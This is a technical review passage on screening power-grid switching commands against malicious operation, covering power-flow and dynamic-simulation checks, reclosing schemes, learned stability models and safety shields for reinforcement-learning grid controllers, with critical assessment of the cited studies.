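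The worst error in a line's calculated flow was under 15%, and the DC method's errors were at least ten times as large. The comparison excluded cases in which the full method found no solution. In some of those cases, the grid may have no steady state, and a check should refuse any command that leads to such a condition. To recognise this condition after only two to four rounds, the check must use the remaining imbalance as well as the flows.

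### Reclosing the breaker

The workshop paper discussed holding each command until the check was complete, and cited a standard that allows up to a second for monitoring and control information to reach a substation. The journal article argued against holding commands because it could mean intercepting every normal operation and would put a strict time limit on the analysis. Its design lets the breaker open and then reverses the command if the check finds it harmful.

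Relays already reclose lines automatically after lightning, using a timer that gives the fault time to clear. The researchers proposed starting the same timer whenever a manual command opens a breaker, and reclosing only if the timer has run out and the check has found the command malicious. The relay takes up to 167 milliseconds to act and the timer typically runs for 500, which gives the check up to 667 milliseconds. On the Polish model, the full power-flow calculation finished with about 67 milliseconds to spare, and the shortened one with more than 400. These figures omit the time the verdict takes to reach the relay, though the command has to travel a similar path.

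So the method predicts a command's effects as a consequence check would, but its verdict takes effect only after the breaker has moved. The grid is still disturbed when the lines are lost and again when they are restored. If the openings have cut off a generator, reclosing carries the danger that the Aurora test demonstrated, and the breaker needs a synchronism check. Reclosing also remedies only the opening of breakers that are normally closed. A harmful change to a generator's output would raise an alarm, and someone would have to reverse it by other means.

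The authors arrived at their margins by comparing measured computing times with figures from a relay manual. They did not connect a relay.

### What the error rates count

The article's summary credits the method with about 0.78% false positives and 0.01% false negatives, in the same sentence as the 200 milliseconds on the Polish model. The figures come from different grids. The 0.78% is the worst result of the four and belongs to the 30-bus grid, while 0.01% is an average over all of them. Broken down by grid, the results were:

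| Test grid | Shortened method: false positives | Shortened method: false negatives | DC method: false positives | DC method: false negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24-bus | 0.00049% | 0.012% | 7.6% | 1.3% |
| 30-bus | 0.78% | 0.013% | 2.6% | 20% |
| 39-bus | 0 | 0.012% | 6.7% | 0.3% |
| 2,736-bus | 0 | 0.00048% | 5.3% | 1.9% |

A false positive here means that the quick method finds an overloaded line and the full method finds none. A false negative is the reverse. The false positive rate would usually be a share of the cases in which the full method finds no overload, and the false negative rate a share of those in which it finds one. Lin and colleagues define the errors but do not state the denominators or the number of cases. A rate of 0.00048% requires more than 200,000 cases even with only one error, yet the random attacks on the Polish model ran in batches of 100. Either the accuracy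 test was far larger, or it counted something smaller than a whole attack, such as individual lines.

Whichever denominator is used, the rates compare the shortcut with another calculation on the same network model, so they measure how much accuracy the shortcut loses. They would look just as good if the model had the wrong line ratings, an error that Rafy's later tests showed to be serious. The test cases were also simulated attacks, many of them large disturbances, rather than records of what operators do.

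With that caution, the rates give a rough idea of the false blocks to expect. If every command in a day is legitimate and harmless, the expected number is the number of commands times the false-positive rate:

| Commands per day | False-positive rate | False blocks per day |
|---|---|---|
| 144 (one every ten minutes) | 0.78% | about 1 |
| 900 (breaker commands in the simulated day) | 0.78% | about 7 |
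| 2,700 (the same day, with changes to settings) | 0.78% | about 21 |
| 900, with the DC method on the Polish model | 5.3% | about 48 |

The actual rate of false blocks would depend on load. An approximate power-flow calculation gives the wrong answer mostly when a line is close to its limit, so false blocks should be rare on a night with low demand and more common at peak load, when refusing a command does the most harm.

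When the detection wrongly blocks an operator's order to open a breaker, the relay closes the breaker again. The operator then has to disable the detection, resend the command and switch the detection back on. While it is off, nothing screens anyone else's commands either. Seven such intervals a day would be a real weakness, and staff might well start leaving the detection off. An override for a single command would be safer.

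The pass rule can also falsely block a command that would reduce an overload. Suppose a line is at 120% of its limit and an operator's switching would bring it down to 105%. The rule would block the command because the line would still be overloaded. The full power flow would lead to the same decision, so the table would not count the block as an error. A check meant for emergencies would have to compare the overload before and after the command.

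### Two commands and one snapshot

Three equal parallel lines, each rated at 100 MW, carry 180 MW in all, or 60 MW each. Two commands arrive close together. The first opens line 1 and the second opens line 2.

| Command | State used for the check | Predicted flows (MW) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open line 1 | 60, 60, 60 | 0, 90, 90 | Pass |
| Open line 2, same snapshot | 60, 60, 60 | 90, 0, 90 | Pass |
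| Open line 2, updated state | 0, 90, 90 | 0, 0, 180 | Block |

Against the same snapshot both commands pass, and together they put 180 MW on a line rated for 100. The check stops the second command if it takes the two in order and starts the second calculation where the first ended. In the notation of the release rule, with $x_0$ the measured state,

$$x_1=f(x_0,a_1),\qquad \text{release } a_2 \text{ only if } f(x_1,a_2)\in S .$$

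Lin and colleagues tested breakers opening simultaneously, and their method treats a single message that lists several breakers as one event. They did not test separate messages that arrive between measurements. Their test bed read the sensors every second, but the polling in NIST's examples is slower, so several commands could arrive between readings. A check therefore has to update its own model of the grid whenever it releases a command. Even if it runs on several processors, it must decide on commands one at a time.

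Updating the model assumes that the equipment obeyed the command, which is cautious when the command opens a line but dangerous when it closes one. If the breaker on line 1 sticks closed, the check needlessly refuses the second command, but nothing is overloaded. For a closing, line 1 might be out of service, with lines 2 and 3 carrying 90 MW each, when a command to close line 1 is followed by one to open line 2. If line 1 closes, lines 1 and 3 end up with 90 MW each. If it doesn't, line 3 has to carry all 180 MW.

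A confirmation from the substation is not always enough to show that a command was carried out. *Sherlock* (2025), a dataset for research on intrusion detection in power grids, gives the example of a compromised remote terminal unit that confirms commands without executing them. A measured current on the line is better evidence that the line has closed.

Even the updated check accepts a command that a cautious operator might reject. Before the first opening, the grid could lose any one of the three lines and leave 90 MW on each of the others. Afterwards, losing either remaining line puts 180 MW on the last. The first command leaves the grid in breach of the N-1 rule, but it passes because no line is overloaded at that moment. A stricter check would run a contingency analysis on the predicted state before releasing the command. On the Polish model, that means more than 3,300 further power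 flows, or about 11 minutes at 0.2 seconds each on the authors' computer. More processors or a DC pre-selection would shorten the analysis, but completing it within 667 milliseconds would be hard.

### Criticism and later work

El Hariri, Faddel and Mohammed, in *An Artificially Intelligent Physical Model-Checking Approach to Detect Switching-Related Attacks*, objected that the Illinois method handles only DNP3, needs a mathematical model that grows more complex with the grid, and gives up accuracy for speed. They are right about DNP3, but that limit is mostly a matter of engineering effort. The Illinois team expected the same sorting of messages to work for other protocols, though each needs its own message reader. The Polish results suggest that the method loses little accuracy on a large grid, at least compared with the full power flow.

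Three researchers at Florida International University replaced the live power-flow calculation with a neural network. They solved the power flow beforehand for 36 single outages on a 14-bus grid and trained the neural network to reproduce the results. Its predicted line loadings were within about 0.6% of the calculated ones. A set of rules then passes the command, passes it with an alert, or discards it.

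That accuracy is weak evidence of how the network would perform in new situations, because the researchers measured it on the same set of cases. The network's input is a code for the outage, with no measurement of load, so its output for a given outage is the same in the evening as at night. The researchers also sent commands in sequence, but the sequence they describe did not test the three-line problem, because the line opened by one command was back in service when the next line opened.

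Their system has the better override, which lets the operator approve a particular disconnection over a separate, encrypted connection while the check stays on. *Physical-Model-Checking to Detect Switching-Related Attacks in Power Systems* (2018), a journal version from the same university, tested the system on a five-bus laboratory grid with real controllers and reported decisions within microseconds.

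The journal version also criticizes two related detection methods for needing a trusted party to collect their data. The same objection applies to the Illinois check. If someone alters a reading between the substation and the control centre, the two monitors will disagree. But if the sensor itself is wrong, through tampering or a wiring error like the one at BC Hydro, both monitors will receive the same false number and agree. *Application of Correlation Indices on Intrusion Detection Systems* (2018), which applies semantic analysis to coordinated attacks, has similar limits. It leaves out attacks by insiders within the protected parts of the network and assumes the control centre's own software is sound.

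The Illinois journal article also left out cases in which generators fall out of step and the grid does not settle into a steady state. In its follow-up paper, *Impact of Malicious SCADA Commands on Power Grids Dynamic Responses*, the group acknowledges that steady-state analysis cannot predict problems that occur during the swings between steady states.

Neither Illinois paper reports a trial on a working grid. The university was also a partner in a project closer to utility practice, which Nuqui (2019) describes for the equipment maker ABB. The partners worked with two utilities, Bonneville Power Administration and Ameren-Illinois, to develop protective devices that use power-system measurements to detect and block attacks. They give May 2016 as the date of their utility demonstrator. The project placed the decision to block in the substations instead of the control centre.

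More recent work has supplied data and test facilities. *Sherlock*, one example, argues for combining checks on the physical process with monitoring of the network and devices. *An Advanced Cyber-Physical System Security Testbed for Substation Automation* (2025) connects real hardware to a simulated grid and examines how much time a defence has to block a false trip signal before it reaches the breaker. Lin and colleagues avoided that deadline by letting the breaker open first.

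## Dynamic simulation of switching commands at the substation

A grid can violate a limit while moving between two acceptable steady states, and a power flow calculation does not show this. Generators speed up or slow down during the transition, and their relays may trip them before the grid reaches the predicted state. Predicting these problems requires a time-domain simulation.

### The swing equation

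A generator holds a constant speed only while its turbine supplies as much power as the grid draws. Any surplus speeds up the rotor, and any shortfall slows it down. The swing equation expresses this:

$$\frac{2H}{\omega_s}\frac{d^2\delta}{dt^2}=P_m-P_e .$$

Here $P_m$ is the mechanical power from the turbine and $P_e$ is the electrical power that the generator delivers, both as fractions of the generator's rating ("per unit"). The rotor angle $\delta$ is measured from a reference that turns at the grid's normal frequency, and $\omega_s$ is the speed corresponding to that frequency, 377 radians per second on a 60 Hz grid. The inertia constant $H$ is the energy stored in the spinning rotor divided by the machine's rating. A machine with $H=4$ seconds stores enough energy to supply its rated output for four seconds. Fuller versions of the equation add a damping term.

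Suppose such a machine has a surplus of 0.5 per unit for 0.2 seconds. In degrees, its acceleration is $180\times60\times0.5/4=1{,}350$ degrees per second squared, so the angle gained is

$$\tfrac12\times1{,}350\times0.2^2=27^\circ .$$

The rotor is now also running 0.75 Hz fast, so the angle keeps growing after the surplus ends. How far it grows depends on the grid. Suppose the machine's output is $\sin\delta$ per unit, so that it normally delivers 0.5 at an angle of 30 degrees, and a nearby short circuit cuts its output to zero for 0.2 seconds. Without damping, the rotor reaches 57 degrees when the fault clears, continues to about 88 degrees and then swings back. If the fault leaves no line out of service, a power flow gives 30 degrees both before and after the fault.

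If the short circuit had lasted 0.3 seconds, the rotor would not have come back and the machine would have fallen out of step with the grid. The longest fault it can survive here, called the critical clearing time, is about 0.27 seconds.

### Switching that passes a power flow

In a follow-up study, the Illinois group looked for switching commands that pass a steady-state check but still disturb the generators. They combined the swing equations of all the generators into one linear system, using the same approximations as a DC power flow, and tried 30,000 random cases of up to four line openings on a 14-bus grid. None of the cases that left the grid in one piece made the linear system unstable.

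This offers limited reassurance because a linear model cannot show a machine falling out of step after a large swing. In the model, the force that pulls a rotor back keeps growing with the angle, whereas the real force weakens beyond 90 degrees. The researchers also had no general proof of stability.

They did find large oscillations. They used the linear model to rank the line openings, then ran the ten worst and ten mildest in PowerWorld, a commercial grid simulator. In the worst case, the frequency peaked at 61.5 Hz, and two generators were more than 0.5 Hz from normal for almost eight seconds, even with their speed governors working. On a larger grid, with 33 generators and 120 lines, they found sets of four line openings that overloaded no line in the steady state but pushed some generators to 62 Hz. A generator's own protection might trip it at that frequency, which would unbalance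 the grid further.

Repeated switching is harder to check. In *A smart grid vulnerability analysis framework for coordinated variable structure switching attacks*, Liu, Mashayekh, Kundur, Butler-Purry and colleagues (2012) found that a sequence of switching operations can destabilise a grid that would be stable if the switch stayed in any one position. Small disturbances build up when they are timed to the grid's motion, like pushes on a swing. A check that starts each simulation from a grid at rest would pass every command in the sequence, so the simulation has to start with the grid still moving from the earlier switching.

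It is less clear how practical such an attack would be. The team developed the idea further in *A Framework for Modeling Cyber-Physical Switching Attacks in Smart Grid* (2013). In *Impact Evaluation of Malicious Control Commands in Cyber-Physical Smart Grids* (2021), Saxena, Xiong and colleagues objected that this framework leaves out the communication network, where varying message delays could disrupt the attack's timing. In *Coordinated Variable Structure Switching in Smart Power Systems*, the original team studied how an operator could steer the grid back to a stable state during an attack. A fixed limit on how often a breaker may operate, like the count of close commands that Zeller proposed, would be simpler and need no network model, but it could delay an operator who has good reason to switch repeatedly.

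### Holding a command while the simulation runs

In *Securing Substations through Command Authentication Using On-the-fly Simulation of Power System Dynamics*, Mashima, Chen and colleagues (2018) proposed simulating the grid's dynamic response to a remote command before the command takes effect. Their design holds the command back, whereas the Illinois design lets the breaker open and recloses it if necessary.

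A gateway at each substation holds the command. This device already translates the control centre's messages for the local equipment. The gateway reports the command to a central server, which simulates the consequences and replies, and the gateway then forwards the command or cancels it. Mashima and colleagues recommend using a physically separate server that monitors the traffic between the control centre and the substations, so it can track the state of the grid without relying on the main control server, which an intruder may have taken over.

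For each command, the server simulates 30 seconds of grid behavior twice, once with the command and once without. The simulation includes automatic reactions, such as a relay tripping an overloaded line. The server first checks for new violations of voltage, frequency or line limits. It then checks whether the grid blacks out or splits into islands, how long that takes, and finally how large the deviations and overloads are.

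This comparison avoids a weakness of the Illinois rule, which blocks a command that reduces an overload without removing it. In one test, the grid lost a generator and would have split after 6.0 seconds without intervention. The planned response was five commands, each disconnecting one load. The first command delayed the split to 6.3 seconds, the second to 6.8 and the third to 8.6, and the fourth prevented it. A rule that required an acceptable final state would have blocked the first three. The Singapore scheme released all five because each improved on the situation before it, and it raised no false alarms in the four other emergencies tested on this grid.

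Common simulators do not accept new commands during a run, so when several commands arrive close together, the server simulates every combination of released and cancelled commands in parallel. The second command needs two pairs of runs, the third needs four and the tenth would need 512. Mashima and colleagues expect such bursts to be rare in normal operation and would treat a very large one as an anomaly in itself. But a storm could also cause one, and the operators' commands would then be legitimate and urgent.

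### What the steady-state check missed

The clearest example is a command that disconnects one generator on a 37-bus test grid. A power flow calculation for the grid after the disconnection put the most heavily loaded line at 81% of its limit and every voltage within 3% of normal. But the dynamic simulation showed the frequency falling to 58.62 Hz before recovering to about 59.8 Hz. It stayed below 59.0 Hz for more than seven seconds, while the cited western North American criterion allows a tenth of a second. An ordinary power flow calculation cannot show this drop because it treats the frequency as fixed and assumes that other generators have already made up the missing power.

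Mashima and colleagues also injected random switching commands during the five emergencies, in 100 trials. The dynamic check flagged 83% of them. A steady-state check for lines loaded to 90% or more missed many of the commands that the dynamic check flagged, and caught none that the dynamic check missed. On a second, 42-bus test grid with a series of faults from a simulated tornado, the dynamic check flagged all 20 injected commands.

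The paper acknowledges that the comparison was not completely fair, since the steady-state check looked only at line loading. It also classes the undetected 17% of commands as harmless because they caused no instability in the simulator. These results, like the Illinois error rates, therefore cannot reveal model mismatch. Such mismatch matters more for a dynamic check than for a power flow, because the simulation also depends on each machine's inertia, governor and relay settings. None of the tests used a sequence timed to the grid's oscillation.

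### Which commands can wait

On the 37-bus grid, the simulation took 458 milliseconds on a desktop computer. Loading the case and extracting the results brought the total to 859 milliseconds, and the researchers allowed about one second in total to include communication and a safety margin. They also simulated the recovery from each generator loss with increasingly delayed commands until a limit was broken. The shortest tolerable delay was about 0.9 seconds, so even on this small grid the check is slightly too slow for the most urgent commands.

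The most urgent commands are usually orders to disconnect customers (load shedding) after a generator fails, because the frequency can keep falling until supply and demand balance. Commands that adjust voltage, curtail surplus renewable output or rearrange the network to save money can generally wait longer. In 2018 the team suggested holding a random share of the commands or assigning priorities by type.

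The follow-up from 2019, by Mashima, Rajendran and colleagues, in *On Optimization of Command-Delaying for Advanced Command Authentication in Smart Grid Systems*, leaves the simulation as it was and works out which load-shedding commands to hold. It maximises

$$\sum_j\sum_{i\in L_j}s_i k_i ,$$

where $L_j$ is the set of loads to shed in emergency $j$, $s_i$ is the size of load $i$ in megawatts, and $k_i$ is its delay, which is either zero or the full checking time. The grid must still stay within its limits in every emergency.

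With a delay of one second, the best setting exempted a single 14 MW load and held the commands for all the others. It scored 613.5, compared with about 641 if every command could have been held. Holding each command with 50% probability scored an average of 313 over ten runs. With a delay of 1.2 seconds, the best setting exempted three loads.

The gateways store the exemptions in advance, and an intruder can disconnect any exempt load without a check. Exempting only small loads limits the damage. Holding commands at random protects less on average, but an intruder cannot predict which commands will be held.

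Larger grids are much slower to simulate. The follow-up gives these times for the simulation alone:

| Model | 30 seconds of motion | 10 seconds of motion |
|---|---|---|
| 37 buses | 0.46 s | not given |
| 37 buses, simplified to 11 | 0.15 s | not given |
| 2,007 buses | 9.13 s | 3.08 s |
| 2,007 buses, simplified to 1,132 | 5.04 s | 1.65 s |
| 2,007 buses, simplified to 447 | 1.68 s | 0.58 s |

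Simplifying the model or shortening the run saves time but can hide harm. A simplified model may omit the line that a command would overload, and a ten-second run cannot show the grid splitting after twelve seconds.

### How much of the grid the check can see

In *Cyber Security and Operational Reliability*, Meliopoulos, Cokkinides and colleagues (2015) placed the calculation in the substation, at the relay that operates the equipment. Their check builds a model from local measurements and blocks a command if its predicted effects are harmful. It does not depend on the links to the control centre, so it can keep working when those links fail or an intruder controls the centre. Meliopoulos and colleagues claim complete coverage because every command to the equipment passes through a relay. They were testing the method in a laboratory, with real hardware connected to a simulated grid.

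The drawback is that a local model covers only part of the grid. It may show that a command would overload a transformer in the same substation, but not that the command would overload a line several substations away. Local measurements also don't show how much reserve other generators have, which largely determines how far the frequency falls when a generator disconnects. Substations could share measurements to cover more of the grid, but Mashima and colleagues object that heavy communication between neighbouring substations gives an intruder more opportunities to supply false data.

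Their own server covers the whole grid but needs working links and accurate measurements. If a link fails while a command is waiting, the gateway must either release the command unchecked or refuse it, and either choice could be wrong for a load-shedding order.

Saxena and colleagues instead built a tool for the operator in the control centre. It simulates suspect commands on a 42-bus grid with 24 substations and produces logs within five seconds, and a person makes the final decision. The tool is quick enough for planned switching but too slow for urgent load shedding. An intruder who sends commands from outside the control centre could avoid it.

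### Learned models in place of the simulation

Researchers have tried to save time by training models to predict simulation results. Most of this work concerns dynamic security assessment, which checks whether the grid in its present state would survive each fault on a list. Researchers run many simulations in advance and train a model on the results, so that it can predict the outcome for the current state without another simulation.

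*Revisiting data-driven dynamic security assessment with a tabular foundation model* (Arowolo, Yang and Cremer, 2026) uses a model pretrained on 100 million synthetic datasets. The model classifies a new case as stable or unstable by comparing it with labelled examples, without further training. On a 68-bus grid with 22 faults, it recognised about 90% of the unstable cases and 97% of the stable ones. It took about 6 milliseconds per case when processing 12,000 cases together on a graphics processor, compared with roughly 200 milliseconds for a simulation.

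The model did worse than its average when instability was rare. For a fault that made only 1% of cases unstable, it recognised 59% of the unstable ones. A command check that missed the other 41% would release unsafe commands, and harmful commands are likely to be rare too. The model was also less accurate for faults at locations missing from its training examples. Arowolo and colleagues advise operators to validate its output before acting.

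Their definition of stability is also narrow. A case counted as stable if no two generators drifted 360 degrees apart within ten seconds, regardless of frequency. The generator disconnection that took the 37-bus grid down to 58.62 Hz could therefore count as stable.

Switching commands cause a further difficulty because they change the grid's layout. Cerar, Sodin and colleagues (2026), in *Archive coverage constrains abstaining retrieval for transient stability screening*, estimated critical clearing times by looking up earlier states with exactly the same switches open and closed. Their method gives no answer if the archive has no match. On a synthetic grid whose layout never changed, it answered in more than 99.99% of cases. On seven months of data from ELES, the Slovenian transmission operator, it answered in only 56% of cases when limited to records that existed at the time. Of the archive's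 1,785 layouts, 1,049 appeared only once. A check on a breaker command would have to look up the layout the command would create, so it might find a match even less often.

Withholding an estimate is safer than guessing, but it means that more states need full simulation. With a clearing-time threshold of 200 milliseconds, and with later records also available to it, the method caught 97.5% of the unsafe Slovenian states and referred 81% of all states for simulation. Most of those referrals were unavoidable, because 62% of all states were unsafe by that threshold. Ordinary regression models performed about as well with the same simulation workload, but they return an estimate even when their training data contain no comparable case.

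Other researchers train a neural network to predict the motion itself. Training penalises a physics-informed network when its output violates known equations, such as the swing equation. *Dynamic Resilience Assessment of Power Systems With Data Center Load Events* (2026) describes one that closely matched a numerical solver over 800 time steps. *Modal-Augmented Chebyshev Physics-Informed Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Power Systems* (2026) reports tests in which a related design predicted the wrong speeds at the start of the motion until the starting speed was built into the model. Without that correction, a check on repeated switching would miss the effect of earlier commands, which the starting speed carries.

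A proven limit on a neural network's errors would make it easier to trust. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) reports that exact proofs scale poorly and are usually feasible only for moderately sized neural networks under linear constraints. *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* (2025) reports the same scaling problem with a learned stability function and relies on empirical tests for medium-sized grids.

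On this evidence, a learned model should not be the only basis for releasing a command that could wait for a simulation. It could reasonably set the order in which commands are simulated, or hold a command that looks dangerous until a simulation confirms the result. Relying on it is easier to justify for the urgent commands that the Singapore scheme cannot hold, which would otherwise go out unchecked. But the model that Arowolo and colleagues tested misclassified about 3% of stable cases. A command check with a similar error rate would refuse about 3% of harmless load-shedding orders in an emergency, when the grid needs them. For these urgent commands, the model could alert the operator without blocking anything.

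## Safety shields for reinforcement-learning grid controllers

No grid operator can let a controller learn by trial and error on a live network. RTE, which runs the French transmission grid, therefore built Grid2Op, an open-source simulator in which a program can operate a model grid, cause a blackout and start again. *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020) describes the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions, which RTE started to interest machine-learning researchers in the problem.

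### Grid2Op and its competitions

The first Learning to Run a Power Network competition opened in May 2019 and lasted six weeks. The organisers ranked entries on ten secret scenarios (*Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers*, 2019). The grid had only 20 lines, 11 loads and 5 generators (*Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality*, 2022). The 2020 edition attracted more than 300 participants and used a standard 118-bus test network. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (2021), by its organisers Marot, Donnot and colleagues, gives the rules and results in detail.

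An agent, the program that plays the game, makes one decision every five simulated minutes for a week, or 2,016 decisions in total. At each step it receives the complete state of the grid, including the flow on every line, the generation and demand at every node, and how long each disconnected line has been out. It can then switch or redispatch. Switching means opening or closing a line, or changing how lines, generators and loads connect inside a substation. It costs little because it reroutes power without changing any generator's output. Redispatch changes the generators' output, which costs money. Even after some simplification, there were more than 70,000 switching actions and 40 adjustable outputs.

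The episode ends as soon as any customer loses supply. This usually happens through a chain of overloads, because the simulator's fixed protection rules disconnect overloaded lines. Under the defaults in Grid2Op's *Parameters*, the simulator disconnects a line that stays above its rating for more than two steps in a row, or immediately if it reaches twice its rating, and keeps it out for ten steps. Organisers can also set a cool-down, which stops the agent from acting on the same line or substation for a period after each switching action, to represent the wear that frequent switching causes.

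Before taking an action, the agent can simulate its effect on the current grid. All ten leading entries on both tracks of the 2020 competition used this function. The learned agents proposed a few promising actions and used simulation to choose among them, which Marot and colleagues took as a sign that the teams did not fully trust the learned decisions. One team's program used no learning and instead worked through an ordered list of 200 switching actions, simulating them. It came second on its track with 49.32 points, behind the winner's 51.06.

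Doing nothing scores 0, and surviving every scenario scores 80. The best result on either track was 59.26. Every agent failed to finish the same 9 of 24 scenarios on one track and the same 7 of 24 on the other. Some of those scenarios may have been impossible to finish, but the scores show that an agent can simulate its actions beforehand and still end in a blackout.

### Shields and the water tank

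Including safety limits in a learned controller's training makes violations rarer but cannot rule them out, especially in situations the training did not cover. *RL2Grid* (2025), a benchmark built on Grid2Op, has a version of its task that includes such limits. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) proposed leaving the learner unchanged and using a separate program, the shield, to enforce safety.

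A pre-emptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, while a post-posed shield checks the action the agent has chosen and replaces it only if it is unsafe. The agent can also submit a ranked list of actions, in which case the shield executes the first safe one. Either type of shield should forbid an action only if it could lead to a safety violation. The shield must stay in place after training because the agent may have learned to rely on its corrections.

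Alshiekh and colleagues explain the method with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Between 1 and 2 litres enter each second while the inlet valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre leaves each second whether the valve is open or closed. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds.

The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because the valve must then stay open for three seconds and the tank can gain 2 litres each second. From 93 litres, the level can reach at most $93+3\times2=99$. A one-step check would allow the valve to open at 95 litres, since the tank would hold at most 97 a second later, but the level could reach 101 before the valve may close. The shield also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because the tank can lose 3 litres before a closed valve may open again.

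The shield finds these numbers by solving a game between the controller and the environment. The controller chooses the valve setting, and the environment chooses any inflow and outflow within the stated ranges. A state is winning if the controller can stay safe forever, whatever inflow and outflow the environment chooses. To find the winning states, the solver first discards every state in which the tank has overflowed or run dry. It then discards every state from which the environment can force the tank into a discarded state, whatever the controller does, and repeats this step until there are no more states to discard. The shield permits only actions that lead to a winning state.

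Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such a shield never runs out of permitted actions, assuming the description of the environment covers everything the real environment can do. If the inflow reaches 3 litres a second, the guarantee no longer holds.

The tank's game had 602 states. A grid with 59 lines, each in or out of service, has more than 500 million billion possible layouts, even without counting loads and cool-downs, so nobody can solve its game by listing every state.

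### Malik's one-step shield

Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, keeps the shield but gives up the game. At each step, a trained neural network proposes an action $\tilde a$. The shield simulates the grid one step ahead and finds the most heavily loaded line. With $\rho_\ell$ for the flow on line $\ell$ as a fraction of its rating, it accepts the proposal if

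$$\max_\ell \rho_\ell\big(f(x,\tilde a)\big)\le 1 .$$

If the proposed action fails the test, the shield searches a small list of precautionary actions and, among those that pass, picks the one that differs from the proposal in the fewest control changes. The neural network trains only on the reward, which penalises overloads and collapse, so it learns nothing about the limits from the shield.

Malik, an electrical engineer at Delhi Technological University, trained the controllers on a 14-bus grid and stopped each test episode at 200 steps, less than 17 hours at the competition's pace. In some versions the controller has two levels: a higher one picks a goal for the grid's layout and a lower one carries it out. The results were:

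| Test | Controller | Average steps | Average peak loading | Refusals per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal running | Unshielded | 164.3 | 0.92 | none |
| Normal running | Shielded | 187.6 | 0.89 | not given |
| Normal running | Random safe actions | 102.1 | 0.96 | not given |
| Forced line outage | Unshielded | 50.35 | 1.21 | none |
| Forced line outage | Shielded | 158.0 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Forced line outage | Two-level, shielded | 200.0 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
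| Larger grid | Unshielded | 200.0 | 0.88 | none |
| Larger grid | Shield only | 200.0 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| Larger grid | Two-level, unshielded | 200.0 | 0.98 | none |
| Larger grid | Two-level, shielded | 200.0 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

In normal operation, the shield added about 23 steps. The random controller lasted only 102 steps even though its actions had passed the check. Refusing bad actions is therefore not enough to run a grid, and an operator or controller still has to find good ones.

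The shield performed best in the outage test, where the shielded controller survived three times as long as the ordinary learned controller. The shield blocked about one in seven proposed actions. Yet peak loading averaged 1.14, well above the limit that the shield enforces. Malik does not explain this, but the shield checks only commands, so it cannot block the outage itself, and afterwards there may be no action that brings every line back below its limit.

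The two-level controller survived every outage episode, and its shield intervened only about once every four episodes, which suggests that the controller was mostly responsible for the result. Malik did not run the controller without its shield in this test, so the shield's exact contribution is unknown.

Malik trained the four controllers on the small grid and tested them on the larger one without retraining. All four lasted the full 200 steps, including the unshielded one, whose peak loading differed from the full system's by 0.01. Because every controller passed, the test cannot show that the combined design transfers best, although Malik presents it as evidence of this. In a separate transfer test, on a grid that Malik does not name, the two-level controller averaged 190.2 steps with 0.1 refusals per episode.

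### How much weight the results can bear

The paper has a single author and reports averages over 20 or 30 episodes without a measure of spread. It also describes the method inconsistently. The shield looks for the nearest safe substitute and uses a limit of 1.0 in the main text, but in the appendix it replaces every refused action with doing nothing and uses a limit of 0.98. The "shield only" variant is a random policy in one place and a trained one in another. The larger grid has 59 lines in one section and 118 buses in another, but 59 lines are too few to connect 118 buses into a single network. The text still contains a placeholder note for inserting the figures.

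According to the appendix, the controller can only do nothing or open one line. If so, it cannot reconnect a line, and a random controller would gradually disconnect the grid through a series of individually acceptable openings. This may be why the random controller lasted half as long as the others. A controller that always did nothing might have done very well. Malik did not test one, although the competitions use it as the zero point for scoring.

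Some variants are named after the control barrier function, a condition that lets a system approach its limit only slowly. The paper gives no such function, and the only test it states is the one-step limit.

Another reason for caution is that the shield predicts with the same simulation engine that then computes the outcome, so line ratings, topology and measurements match exactly. The shield may still be wrong about the next step's demand, but it faces no model mismatch of the kind Rafy tested. Malik acknowledges that a real installation would need a fast substitute model or cautious approximations. The results are best read as showing what a one-step shield can do under ideal conditions.

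### Ranking actions before simulating them

A shield that searches for a substitute for an unsafe action has to simulate candidates one after another. Simulating more candidates makes the decision safer but slower, as Dogoulis and Cordy (2026) describe in *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*. Their method tries to avoid this trade-off by predicting which actions are worth simulating.

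The controller does nothing until the most heavily loaded line passes a warning threshold. A neural network then estimates, for each available action $a$, the peak loading $\hat R(a)$ that would follow. The authors trained this network on the results of one-step simulations. They turn its estimates into probabilities with a Gibbs distribution, a formula borrowed from physics:

$$p(a)\propto e^{-\hat R(a)/\tau}.$$

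A smaller $\tau$ strengthens the preference for actions with lower predicted peaks. With $\tau=0.05$, an action with a predicted peak of 0.90 gets about 7.4 times the weight of one with a predicted peak of 1.00. The method keeps the highest-ranked actions, adds this preference to the scores of a separately trained controller, and samples an action from the combined scores.

Dogoulis and Cordy compared it with exhaustive one-step simulation on two grids. On the third, they used LJN, an agent adapted from the winner of a 2023 competition:

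| Grid | Actions available | Actions kept | Compared with | Share of its reward | Time per step | Its time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | 209 | 64 | Exhaustive simulation | 100% | 0.032 ms | 0.190 ms |
| 36 substations | 66,978 | 512 | Exhaustive simulation | 94.6% | 0.924 ms | 184 ms |
| 118 buses | 73,357 | 512 | LJN | 62% | 32 ms | 81 ms |

On the middle grid, the method was about 200 times faster and earned about 5% less reward. On the hardest grid, where an opponent also disconnects lines, it lasted an average of 435 steps (about 36 hours of a simulated week), while LJN lasted 718 (about 60 hours). Part of the gap arises because the controller was designed to take only one switching action at a time, although the rules allow several. Each figure is an average over only five episodes.

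The saving matters less if a decision is due every five minutes, since 184 milliseconds is already a tiny part of that. It helps in training, which takes many steps, and it would help on a full-sized network. Lin and colleagues reached 0.2 seconds per power flow on the Polish grid. At that speed, simulating 66,978 actions would take nearly four hours, compared with less than two minutes for a list of 512.

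The ranking cannot reject an action, so it is not a shield. If every action on the short list leaves a line overloaded, the controller still takes one of them. If the neural network underestimates the loading an action would cause, it ranks that action too high. An exact simulation of the chosen action would catch this error and would take only one more power-flow calculation. The controller could then fall back on the next action in the ranking. This would be a sensible way to combine the two methods, but it would still look only one step ahead.

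### A safe step into a dead end

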